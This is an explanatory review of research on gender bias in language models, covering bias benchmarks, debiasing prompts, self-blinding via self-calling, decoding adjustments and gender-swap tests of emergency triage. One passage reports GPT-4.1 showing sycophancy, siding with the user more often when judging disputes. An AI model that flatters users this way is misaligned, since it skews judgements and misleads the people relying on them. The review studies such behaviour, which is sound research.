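No correlation between the association score and downstream bias held across all tasks and conditions. For coreference, word2vec embeddings showed a moderate positive correlation, while fastText embeddings showed none. FastText builds words from fragments, so changing one word also affects others that share its fragments. For hate speech in English, the correlation with the recall gap was positive when the embeddings were adjusted but negative when text was removed, meaning that a better association score then went with a larger gap. For hate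 speech in Spanish, the two measures of gender bias showed no positive correlation.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed while training each system, so task training could not have overwritten the debiasing. This suggests that changed weights don't fully explain the gap that Kaneko and colleagues found in 2024. The layers that a developer adds for a task can also learn bias.

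The tests may explain part of the mismatch. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* repeated the analysis with association tests built from the words in the downstream tests. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined an association measure that had correlated strongly with downstream bias when both were computed on the same dataset. The relationship disappeared when it computed the association measure on a different dataset ($r^2 = 0.025$).

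Sivakumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same WinoBias sentences and bias measure for two tasks. Instruction-tuned models first continued the text and then answered a multiple-choice question about it. Across 40 occupations, the biases in the two tasks had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four of these models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and at least 0.96 in two models without instruction tuning.

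This is far above the 0.31 to 0.42 that Kaneko and colleagues found for WinoBias with in-context learning, but the two figures measure different things. Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model, while Kaneko and colleagues compared whole models. The amount of bias can also differ greatly even when the correlation across occupations is high. In Llama 3 70B, average bias was 22.0% when the model continued the text and 9.9% when it answered the question, although the same occupations leaned male or female in both cases.

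*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that other studies of prompting and text generation also find a closer link than fine-tuning studies do. It adds that this research has mostly left out automated decisions based on structured data, such as a table of applicants.

### Short tests against stories, personas and exercises

Even a test of a model's answers may not reflect how people use the model. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, call many standard benchmarks "trick tests" because they use contrived situations to bring out a stereotype. An example is guessing whether an unknown girl or boy is bad at maths, which hardly anyone asks a chatbot to do.

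Their short test gives a model the name of an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and compares the probabilities of 11 male and 11 female words coming next. They used 20 occupations with mostly male workers and 20 with mostly female workers. For the same 40 occupations, they then had the models write three longer kinds of text:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, of up to 1,000 tokens
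- a persona, meaning a profile of an imaginary customer for product research, of up to 150 tokens
- a paragraph for someone learning English, of up to 100 tokens

Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts for each combination of occupation and use. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and otherwise as female. Texts without gendered pronouns were left out.

Lum and colleagues computed three scores for both the short test and the longer texts. For occupation $o$, let $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$ be the male and female shares, and let $p_o^s$ and $p_o^a$ be the shares that fit and contradict the stereotype. Then

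$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_o |p_o^m - p_o^f|$$

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_o (p_o^m - p_o^f)$$

$$\text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_o (p_o^s - p_o^a)$$

A model that made everyone male would score 1 for neutrality (the worst value, despite the name), 1 for skew and 0 for stereotype. A model that always followed the stereotype would score 1 for neutrality, 0 for skew and 1 for stereotype.

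The comparison covered three sizes of Llama-2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. GPT-4 and Mixtral also wrote the longer texts, but they were left out because Lum and colleagues could not get the next-word probabilities needed for the short test. The table shows how closely the short test's ranking of the seven models matched their ranking in each use.

| Use | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
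| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average rank correlation is 0.12. Of the three sizes of Llama-2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on the short test by all three scores. It was also the least biased in three of the nine combinations of score and use, the number expected from choosing among the three models at random. When Lum and colleagues chose among all seven models, the short test did not identify the least biased one in any of the nine combinations.

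With only seven models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study cannot rule out a moderate relationship. Results for the different uses were also only weakly correlated with one another, with average rank correlations of 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. Sampling error can explain little of this, because with 30 texts for each of 40 occupations, the standard error of the skew score is at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1.

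The short test was better at identifying which occupations a model treats as male or female. Lum and colleagues repeated the comparison within each Llama-2 model, using ten wordings for the short test and ten for each use. Averaged over the wordings, the rank correlation for skew across the 40 occupations was between 0.33 and 0.66 for every model and use. Carpenters leaned male and receptionists female in both kinds of test. But the correlations were mostly near zero when only one side of the comparison used all ten wordings, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figures.

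A short test may therefore show which jobs to worry about without showing which model is fairest. The study covers only one unusually bare test, so it does not show how well BBQ or StereoSet would predict bias in the same uses. The models it tested are also old. Giskard's *StereoTales* (2026) reports that 23 leading models all produced harmful stereotypes when they wrote stories freely, including content that the same models rated as harmful when asked. Giskard developed the test and has a commercial interest in such findings, but the result again suggests that recognising a stereotype and avoiding it in writing are separate abilities.

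### What a downstream evaluation needs

Lum and colleagues' results limit what a better benchmark score can show about a debiased model, although they did not debias any models themselves. Before claiming that debiasing has made a particular use fairer, a developer has to test that use on the final system. This means testing a fine-tuned classifier after its last round of training, and a chatbot with the full prompt it will receive. Kaneko and colleagues consider it a substantial risk to deploy a model without such a test, even with in-context learning, where they found the higher correlations.

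The test cases should resemble real requests. Lum and colleagues say that an English teacher should test a model on the kind of material she plans to create, and not rely even on the exercise prompts in their own paper. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* went further and based its evaluation on real chat data. A language model judged the responses for bias, and independent human ratings supported its judgements.

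The developer also needs results for the same cases with and without debiasing. To tell whether the gender-related content caused the change, the developer can also test a model given the same amount of extra training on unswapped text, or a prompt with a neutral sentence in place of the preamble.

The measure of bias has to fit the harm the use could cause. In recruitment, the measure could be the gap between the share of qualified women and the share of qualified men whom the system recognises. The developer should report both shares as well as the gap. A question-answering test should include questions with a definite answer.

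Finally, the test has to be large enough. Suppose a system recognises about 70% of qualified applicants. With 100 women and 100 men, the standard error of the gap is about 6.5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is about 2 points. Adding applicants does not remove the variation between prompt wordings or training runs, so the developer also has to repeat the test across several of each.

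## Asking a model to set gender aside or answer for both genders

Someone who uses a model to help decide on loans or job applications may want the decision it would make without knowing the person's gender. The direct way to get it is blinding, which removes gender and other group information from the prompt. A quicker way is to leave the information in and tell the model to disregard it. Other methods get one answer for a woman and one for a man, then combine the two.

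### DiscrimEval

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiscrimEval, the dataset behind much of this work. It contains 70 yes/no decisions, written with the help of a language model, that range from granting a visa to going on a date. In one, a firm is deciding whether to make an offer to a junior accountant who has glowing references but would need a lot of training. "Yes" is meant to be the better outcome for the person in every case. Each decision is repeated for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which makes 9,450 prompts.

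Tamkin and colleagues ran the test on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, and estimated how far each attribute shifted the log-odds of "yes" compared with a white man of 60. A shift of 1 would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The researchers then added instructions to the prompts. In one of the most effective, they told the model that the personal details were there only because of a technical quirk, and asked it to decide as if it had seen a profile without them. With this instruction, the average shift was only about 0.15, and the correlation with the original decisions was about 0.92.

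The high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The original decisions were biased, so agreement with them is not obviously good. The correlation is also unaffected by any change that shifts all cases equally. If an instruction raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3 in every case, the correlation would be 1, although many refusals would have become approvals. To test whether Claude 2.0 decided as if it had seen a redacted profile, one would have to compare these decisions with the ones it makes when shown redacted profiles.

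### The blinded answer as a yardstick

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, made that comparison with two other models. They first dropped five flawed decisions from the dataset's 70. In two of them, including whether to suspend someone's account permanently, "no" was the better outcome for the person. Another gave a gender to the therapist and a race to the patient.

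In the remaining prompts, versions that should have differed only in race usually differed in other words too, and only 8.5% of the groups were otherwise identical. Prompts about joining the army described 60-year-olds as "young", "older" or "elderly", depending on their race and gender. A model might respond to those words and so appear to discriminate.

Christian and Mazor therefore wrote a single template for each of the 65 remaining decisions. A program fills in one of two genders, with matching pronouns, and one of four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white), which gives 65 × 2 × 4 = 520 prompts. They left out age because it often made a case absurd, such as a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher. Each decision also has a blinded version that mentions neither gender nor race and calls the person "they".

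The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each prompt $i$, let $r_i$ be the log-odds of "yes", and let $b_i$ be the log-odds for the blinded version of the same decision. The measure is the average distance between them:

$$r_i = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{520}\sum_{i=1}^{520} |r_i - b_i|$$

With no special instruction, the distance was 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A shift of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds by 47. That could raise a probability from 50% to 98%, but it could also raise one from 95% to 99.9%, which would hardly matter. Christian and Mazor give no flip rate, so it is unclear how many decisions would have changed.

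Part of the distance may not be bias, because blinding also shortens the text and changes its pronouns, and even harmless rewording can shift a model's log-odds. But gender and race did have a systematic effect. In both models, they helped predict the responses even after the analysis accounted for the blinded answers.

### Instructions that made the distance larger

Christian and Mazor tried three short instructions. They told the model not to discriminate, told it to ignore gender and race, or asked what it would have decided if it had not known them.

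They also tried a longer procedure, in which the user first asked the model to rewrite the case to remove gender and race. The researchers inserted a correct rewrite as the model's reply, so that poor rewriting could not affect the result. The user then asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to judge only the new text.

| Prompt | Distance, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance, GPT-4.1 |
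|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore gender and race | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only the rewritten case | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and the instruction that asked most directly for the blinded answer moved them the most. A shift of 9.24 in log-odds is enough to raise a probability from 1% to 99%.

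Christian and Mazor compare this to hindsight bias, in which people find it hard to reconstruct what they would have thought before they learned something. A model has this difficulty partly because the original case is still in the context, and the probability of "yes" depends on everything in the context.

The instructions also add text to the prompt, which could shift the answers whatever the case contains. Gao and Kreiss found that models changed their choice of pronouns when a prompt mentioned gender or looked like a test. Adding the same instructions to the blinded cases, which have no gender to ignore, would test this. If those answers shifted too, the wording of the instruction would account for part of the distance.

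### How group bias can fall while the distance grows

The instructions looked better when judged by the average difference between groups. The three short ones mostly reduced the models' biases, though both models still favoured Black people, and two of the three slightly strengthened Qwen's preference for women. With the rewritten case, neither gender nor race had a significant average effect in either model. But using the rewritten case also almost doubled the distance between GPT-4.1's answers and its blinded answers, and almost tripled it for Qwen.

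An instruction can close the gap between genders but move answers further from the blinded ones if it shifts everyone in the same direction. Suppose the log-odds of approving a loan are 0, a 50% chance, when the model can't see the applicant's gender. When it can, the log-odds are 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, so their chances are 73% and 27%. If an instruction then moves both to 3, the gap disappears, but each applicant has a 95% chance and is 3 units from the blinded answer instead of 1. Qwen's answers became more favourable on average with all three short instructions. With the rewritten case, GPT-4.1 leaned more towards "yes" than when blinded, and Qwen leaned more towards "no".

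Opposite biases can also cancel out across decisions. If a model favours men in one decision and women in another, an average may show no bias even though both decisions are biased. In a decision about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 went from favouring men by 0.67 to favouring women by 1.95 when asked to decide as if it did not know the applicant's gender. On the same scholarship, Qwen went from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

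A distance of zero would rule out both problems, but the decisions could still be poor. DiscrimEval's questions have no correct answers, and a blinded model may be too strict or too lenient even if it gives the same answer for everyone with the same qualifications.

### Why telling a model to ignore gender is not enough

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Fairness*, use a causal diagram to explain why different prompts block different routes to bias. They begin with how selection can make two unrelated diseases appear connected in hospital records, because the records cover only people ill enough to be admitted. Training text is also selective, containing more male CEOs and female secretaries than an even mix would, so a model learns to connect gender with these jobs even though neither causes the other.

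Gender can affect a model's decision through words that state it, such as "she", or through facts that do not mention gender, if the model associates a job or situation with women or men. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of prompt. Their example is a sentence in which a driver offers a teacher a ride, "but she had an accident on the way", and the model has to work out who "she" is.

| Aim of the prompt | Example | What can still cause bias |
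|---|---|---|
| Rely on facts without gender | Point out that a driver is more likely than a teacher to have the accident here | The word "she" |
| Offset the learned association | Assume that women and men are equally common in both jobs | The word "she", and associations the prompt does not cover |
| Avoid gendered words | Do not use gender information to answer | The model's association of each job with a gender |

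Telling a model to ignore gender or not to discriminate belongs in the last row. Oba and colleagues' preambles are closer to the middle row, since they are meant to offset an association with counterexamples.

Li and colleagues argue that the decision becomes independent of gender if the three kinds of prompt together fully achieve their aims. Strictly, this requires the facts and the gendered text, as the model represents them, to be independent of gender when taken together, not just separately. For comparison, seeing one of two tossed coins doesn't help you guess whether they match, but you know once you see both. No prompt is certain to achieve its aim, so the scheme needs experiments to support it.

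The main experiment used WinoBias. For the harder half of the sentences, Li and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each of the two jobs in turn and asked the model which version was more likely in real life. They put its answer into the prompt for the original question and added that men and women were equally likely to hold either job. In GPT-4, the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 15.5 points to 2.2. Accuracy on the anti-stereotypical sentences rose from 82.5% to 94.6%, while accuracy on the stereotypical ones fell by about one point.

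Claude 2 benefited less. Its gap fell from 24.6 points to 1.1, but mainly because its accuracy on stereotypical sentences fell from 92% to 75%. The model often gave the wrong answer to the question without the pronoun, then repeated the mistake on both kinds of sentence.

Among the separate parts of the prompt, giving the model a conclusion it had reached without gender worked much better than asking it to reason as if gender were absent. Telling Claude 2 not to use gender left a gap of 27.8 points, slightly more than with no instruction. In a test of GPT-4, the gap started at 18.9 points. The assumption of equal numbers lowered it only to 18.3, while the answer to the gender-free question lowered it to 4.8.

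Li and colleagues also applied this idea to DiscrimEval. They removed the personal details from each case, had the model decide, and then included that decision in the prompt with the full case. When combined with instructions against discrimination, this narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups in all four models tested, but never eliminated it.

### Self-calling

In Li and colleagues' procedure, the researchers set up the blinded question. Christian and Mazor let the model do this through self-calling, using a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns the reply. The copy receives nothing else from the conversation, so if the prompt leaves out gender and race, no explicit mention of them can affect the answer.

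Without an instruction about bias, Qwen almost never used the tool and GPT-4.1 used it in 3% of cases. The table shows the results for each instruction. The lower rows are shares of the calls the models made.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Used the tool: do not discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Used the tool: ignore gender and race | 30% | 24% |
| Used the tool: decide as if you did not know | 8% | 35% |
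| Call stated the person's gender: ignore / did not know | 16% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
| Call contained gendered pronouns: ignore / did not know | 78% / 65% | 33% / 18% |

Pronouns were the most common way prompts revealed gender. A prompt that omits "female" but keeps "she" still reveals it. Some calls also left out the question, even though the copy could not read the earlier conversation. Multiplying the rates in the table shows that GPT-4.1 consulted a copy without revealing gender in at most about 16% of cases when told to ignore gender, and at most about 29% when asked to decide as if it did not know the person's gender.

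Christian and Mazor then tested separately whether the models would accept a blinded answer if they had one. They wrote clean redacted prompts, presented them as the model's own calls, and showed the model a "yes" or a "no" from the copy. If $p$ is the probability that the blinded copy answers "yes", the final probability is

$$P(\text{yes}) = p \cdot P(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy: yes}) + (1 - p) \cdot P(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy: no})$$

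For example, if the blinded copy has a 70% chance of answering "yes" and the model follows the copy's answer 95% of the time, whether that answer is "yes" or "no", the model's chance of answering "yes" is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 68\%$, close to the copy's 70%.

Both models followed the copy in the great majority of cases. With all three short instructions, the answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage. This is the best result of any method in the study, but it depends on redactions the researchers supplied. The models' own calls were much less reliable. Both models are now dated, and newer ones may well redact better.

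The model that makes the final decision still has access to the person's gender and can overrule the copy. Christian and Mazor found signs of this in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. GPT-4.1 judged disputes between the user and someone else after a copy had judged them from a prompt that didn't identify the user's side. It followed the copy in 83% of cases when the copy's verdict favoured the user and in 76% when it did not. Any disagreement is visible because the record contains both the redacted prompt and the copy's reply.

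For an organisation that processes standard forms, it is simpler to have ordinary software delete the relevant fields and replace the pronouns, and then use the blinded answer directly. Self-calling is more useful in open conversation, where nobody knows in advance which details will need redacting. It requires an extra run of the model for each decision, so the user waits longer.

### What a redacted text still reveals

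Blinding removes explicit mentions of gender, but other facts may still point to it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, uses the term "fairness through unawareness" for the idea that a system is fair if it does not explicitly use group information. It describes this as generally insufficient, because facts such as where a person lives can stand in for the missing information. The insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example had the same problem when it priced by car colour and overcharged one group.

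Word choice can also reveal gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. After names and other explicit signs of gender were removed, simple classifiers based on word frequencies could still predict gender well for résumés from ChatGPT and Gemini, and moderately well for those from Qwen 3. Applicants who write their résumés with a chatbot may therefore reveal their gender through words the chatbot chose. However, these classifiers were trained to detect gender, and a hiring model might not use the same clues.

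The opposite risk is that a model discards too much. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) tests this by giving a model a person's report about a coloured chip as evidence of which of two urns someone drew. If the prompt describes the person as Black, a model that avoids using race can ignore only the description, or it can ignore the report as well. When the prompt did not describe the person, the model treated the report as worthless in only 13% of sessions. The paper argues that discarding the report along with the description hides bias instead of removing it, because the model never openly trusts one group less than another. A model can therefore avoid any visible use of gender and still disadvantage a person by ignoring their evidence.

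### Merging an answer for a woman with an answer for a man

When giving advice, a model can answer the question for both genders and merge the answers, so that nobody misses a suggestion because of their gender. This is an alternative to hiding gender.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, tried this with 434 real questions about education, jobs, investment and health from Reddit, Quora and the finance site MarketWatch. They made a female and a male version of each question. When asked how to choose a college, GPT-3.5 put academic programmes first for boys and a safe campus first for girls, though each list included advice that could also help the other gender.

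Their measure of information is the entropy of the words in an answer:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of the answer's words that are the word $x$. With logarithms to base 2, an answer of 100 different words has an entropy of 6.6, and one that uses 50 words twice each has 5.6. Entropy therefore measures variety of vocabulary. An answer can score well and still be wrong, or be full of stereotypes.

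By this measure, answers for women and for men differed little consistently when the researchers averaged over a whole topic, but individual questions varied more. They ran each version 50 times, and entropy differed significantly for 3% to 38% of questions, depending on the model and topic. Some of these are false positives, since a test at the 5% level will flag about one question in twenty even without any bias.

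GPT-4o also judged which answer in each pair contained more information. It usually chose the man's, including in 81% of cases for health questions answered by Llama 3. But in the published procedure the man's answer always comes first, so a judge that tends to favour the first text would produce some of this imbalance. Answer order cannot be the whole explanation, because the imbalance was much smaller for GPT-4 Turbo and sometimes favoured women.

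The merging method has four steps:

1. The model rewrites the user's question from a woman's perspective and from a man's.
2. It answers both versions separately.
3. It combines the answers, with instructions to keep all the information from each.
4. If the result does not have a higher entropy than both originals, the model tries again with instructions to enrich the vocabulary, and then to keep as many of the listed options as possible. If no attempt succeeds, the program takes the one with the highest entropy.

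Prabhune and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the merged answer had higher entropy than both originals for 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the topic and the gender in the original question. But the procedure selects answers for high entropy and includes a prompt for a richer vocabulary, so high scores on this measure were likely. After merging, average entropy was similar whichever gender the question mentioned, but for this model the difference had not been significant before merging either.

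The college example supports the idea better than these figures do, because a merged list would give every reader information on both academic programmes and campus safety. A fuller test would have people check whether the merged answers keep the useful points and drop the stereotypes. It would also compare them with the answer to a question that mentions no gender, which takes one run of the model instead of at least three.

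Merging the two answers does not suit a yes/no decision. If the model would approve a man's loan and refuse a woman's, there is no text to combine, so someone still has to choose between the answers.

### Combining the two at every word

*All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models* (Banerjee, Java and colleagues, 2023) presents CAFIE, a method that compares predictions for the two genders earlier, while the model is choosing each word. A program finds words such as "woman" in the prompt and replaces them with words for another group. The model then computes next-word probabilities for both prompts, and the program uses the difference to adjust the probabilities for the original prompt. Gupta and colleagues blended such predictions during training, but CAFIE leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the probabilities each time the model writes.

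Let $P(v)$ be the probability of the word $v$ after the original prompt and $P'(v)$ its probability after the swapped one. With a single swapped prompt, Banerjee and colleagues' equations reduce to

$$P_{\text{fair}}(v) \propto P(v)\,\Big[1 - \alpha \tanh\big(\lambda\,(P(v) - P'(v))\big)\Big]$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0, so a word that is equally likely after both prompts keeps its probability. A word that is more likely after the original prompt loses probability, and a word that is more likely after the swapped prompt gains it, at most roughly doubling. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\lambda$ sets how sensitive it is to small differences. Setting $\alpha = 0.99$ and $\lambda$ to around 1,000 worked best. With these settings, the continuation of "That woman works as a" changed from a nurse in a hospital to a consultant for the US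 government.

The table gives scores before and after the adjustment. The ideal score is 50 on the two bias tests and 100 on language modeling. The language modeling score covers all of StereoSet's groups.

| Model | StereoSet, gender | CrowS-Pairs, gender | Language modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 62.7 → 53.3 | 57.3 → 50.0 | 91.0 → 87.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 67.6 → 55.6 | 59.2 → 51.5 | 91.8 → 87.3 |
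| Pythia 6.9B | 69.4 → 58.7 | 63.4 → 43.9 | 93.0 → 84.7 |

The bias scores improved a great deal in both sizes of GPT-2, while language modeling scores fell by about 4 points. Pythia, the largest model, lost 8 points in language modeling, and on CrowS-Pairs it now rated the anti-stereotyped sentence as more likely in more than half of the pairs.

The formula suggests how such an overcorrection can occur. Suppose "nurse" has a probability of 0.003 after "She works as a" and 0.001 after "He works as a". Before rescaling, the adjustment changes these probabilities to about 0.00014 and 0.00195. The word goes from three times as likely for a woman to 14 times as likely for a man. If both original probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the ratio would fall only from 3 to 2.9. The method can therefore reverse the stereotype for common words and leave it almost intact for rare ones. As with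 Gupta and colleagues' blending, pronouns such as "her" would need an exception.

A plain average of the two sets of probabilities avoids the reversal, because the model then makes the same prediction for both genders. When Banerjee and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 large, the combined StereoSet score for gender was 65.5, compared with 77.3 with the tanh formula and about 60 with no adjustment. The low score may be partly due to the test, since a model that treats women and men identically may still give StereoSet's stereotyped word a higher probability because it is more common. Banerjee and colleagues also compared settings on StereoSet's gender items, which gives the tanh formula an advantage on that test.

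CAFIE needs at least two sets of probabilities for every word it produces, which roughly doubles the computation. It also needs the full probability distribution, which commercial services often don't provide. GPT-4.1's interface, for instance, gave Christian and Mazor only the 20 most likely tokens, which is usually enough to compare "yes" with "no" but not enough to adjust probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

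## Gender-swapped patients and the need for a control

Language models sometimes change their answers after trivial rewording, or even when they receive exactly the same prompt twice, so a changed answer after a gender swap does not by itself show that a model treats women and men differently. Researchers therefore need a control that measures how often answers change when gender stays the same. In one medical study from May 2026, gender swaps changed 10% to 44% of emergency triage decisions, depending on the model. But in another from the same month, harmless paraphrases changed almost as many answers as gender swaps did.

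### Pairs of emergency patients

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested language models on triage, which means deciding how urgently each patient in an emergency department needs care. The main triage scale in the United States, the Emergency Severity Index, runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

The 9,368 cases come from the records of a Boston hospital. Each lists the patient's age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, pain level and medications. The records contain no names, so Young and Matthews added a first name typical of the patient's gender and race. They copied each case with the other gender and a new name from the same racial group. In one pair, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "DeShawn, 59-year-old male", with the same abdominal pain, rapid breathing and blood pressure.

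Some swaps would create an impossible patient, such as a man with an ovarian complaint. Young and Matthews excluded obstetric cases from the start and did not pair another 22 cases because they involved pregnancy or organs that only one sex has. That left 9,346 pairs. Sex can still be medically relevant in some of these pairs, so a changed answer is not always an error.

The five models were Google's Gemini-3-Flash, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano. Each model assessed every case in four ways:

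- The baseline prompt asks for an urgency level and a brief justification.
- The chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to work through the complaint, the vital signs and the likely need for resources before it answers.
- The debiasing prompt tells the model to use only clinical severity and not to let age, gender, race or name influence it.
- The blind version uses the baseline prompt but deletes the line with the patient's name, age and gender and changes any remaining pronouns to "they".

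A pair counts as a flip if its two versions receive different levels. To see which gender is disadvantaged more often, Young and Matthews also compute a female-to-male ratio. They divide the number of flips in which the female version gets the less urgent level by the number in which the male version does. A ratio of 1 means the flips favour neither gender.

### What the debiasing prompt changed

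The table gives the flip rate, followed by the female-to-male ratio.

| Model | Baseline | Debiasing prompt | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% / 1.34 | 11.7% / 1.10 | 0.5% / 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% / 2.15 | 11.3% / 2.12 | 11.9% / 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% / 0.92 | 34.3% / 1.05 | 13.5% / 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% / 1.11 | 38.1% / 0.80 | 4.8% / 0.99 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% / 0.92 | 48.9% / 0.96 | 63.5% / 0.99 |

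DeepSeek had the strongest bias at baseline. It rated the female version as less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the male version in about 4%. For chest pain, it rated the female version as less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version in 10.

In Gemini, the debiasing prompt reduced the ratio from 1.34 to 1.10. Accuracy, measured as agreement with the levels that hospital staff had assigned, was almost unchanged (0.598 before and 0.601 after, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The flip rate stayed at 11.7%, so just as many decisions changed, but the changes were less tilted against women. The 95% confidence intervals for the two ratios (1.19 to 1.52 and 0.97 to 1.24) overlap slightly, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

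The same prompt hardly affected DeepSeek but made two other models far less consistent. Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%, while both models' agreement with hospital staff fell. Young and Matthews suggest that fairness instructions can draw a model's attention to gender. The ratio supports this for GPT-4.1-Nano, which now rated the male version as the less urgent one clearly more often than the reverse. Mistral's flips, however, went both ways about equally, so the prompt may just have made its answers less stable. Sending the same case twice with the debiasing prompt would have helped distinguish these explanations.

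Chain-of-thought prompting did worse. Agreement with hospital staff fell in all five models, and the flip rate rose in four of them. DeepSeek's rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. Gemini's stayed about the same, but only because the model now put 93% of patients at level 1, which leaves little room for flips.

### Flips between identical texts

Blinding almost eliminated flips in Gemini and halved them in GPT-4.1-Nano. It made little difference in DeepSeek and Mistral, and Nemotron's flip rate rose by 20 points.

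These results are odd because blinding removes the first line, which is the only difference between Keisha's case and DeShawn's. Gender bias therefore cannot explain a difference between the answers, and the remaining flips must be variation from one run to the next. Young and Matthews set the temperature to 0, which makes the software pick the most probable token every time, but even then models do not always reproduce their answers.

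Young and Matthews measured this variation directly only for Gemini, by sending it 500 cases twice. The level changed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs, or 0.4%. The blind results suggest a much higher rate in DeepSeek and Mistral, about as high as their flip rates after a gender swap. The comparison is not exact, since blinding also removes the patient's age, and a model may be less consistent when it has less information about a case.

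The direction of DeepSeek's flips is strong evidence of gender bias, although its flip rate alone would suggest none. Random variation should favour neither gender, and in the blind pairs the ratio was 1.00. With gender visible, it was 2.15 (confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44).

### Separating name, gender and age

Young and Matthews repeated the test on Gemini and DeepSeek with smaller changes to see which part of the swap mattered. The table again gives flip rates and female-to-male ratios.

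| Difference from the original case | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Other gender and new name | 11.7% / 1.34 | 12.0% / 2.15 |
| Other gender, same name | 19.2% / 1.00 | 11.0% / 1.57 |
| New name, same gender and race | 18.5% / 0.82 | 9.9% / 1.02 |
| No name or gender, same age | 18.0% / 0.95 | 12.9% / 1.25 |

Changing the name Keisha to Aaliyah serves as a control, because the patient's gender and race stay the same. It caused nearly as many flips as changing the gender alone, in both models, so most of the flips do not seem specific to gender. In DeepSeek, though, only the changes that involved gender skewed the flips against women.

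Young and Matthews conclude that Gemini's bias against women arises only when name and gender change together. This conclusion is doubtful, because they ran Gemini on the smaller changes through a different cloud service from the one they used for the original cases. Differences between the services could explain why each smaller change caused more flips than the full swap.

They also attribute DeepSeek's ratio of 1.25 in the last row to the patient's age, since the ratio fell to 1.00 when they removed age as well. But the two figures come from different comparisons. The 1.25 comes from comparing a case without gender to its original, which still states the gender, while the 1.00 comes from comparing two identical texts, where one would expect a ratio near 1 whether or not age matters. Age could still affect how strongly a model reacts to gender. For example, Gemini's baseline ratio was 0.91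 for patients under 45 and 2.13 for those aged 65 or over.

### A paraphrase matched for length

Yang and colleagues ask whether flips after a gender swap are due to gender. Replacing "male" with "female" changes the patient's gender, but it necessarily changes the prompt's wording too. They therefore measure the effect of wording separately, using a paraphrase meant to keep the meaning.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the swap does, because longer edits change more answers. Comparing a swap of a few words with a complete rewrite would therefore make the swap look harmless. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60% of the tokens.

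Their procedure has three steps:

1. A program counts how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the swapped version, and divides by the length of the original.
2. GPT-5.2 paraphrases the original and tries to change the same percentage of tokens.
3. The program measures the result and asks for another attempt until the two percentages are within half a point of each other. After 50 failures, it keeps the closest attempt that does not exceed the target.

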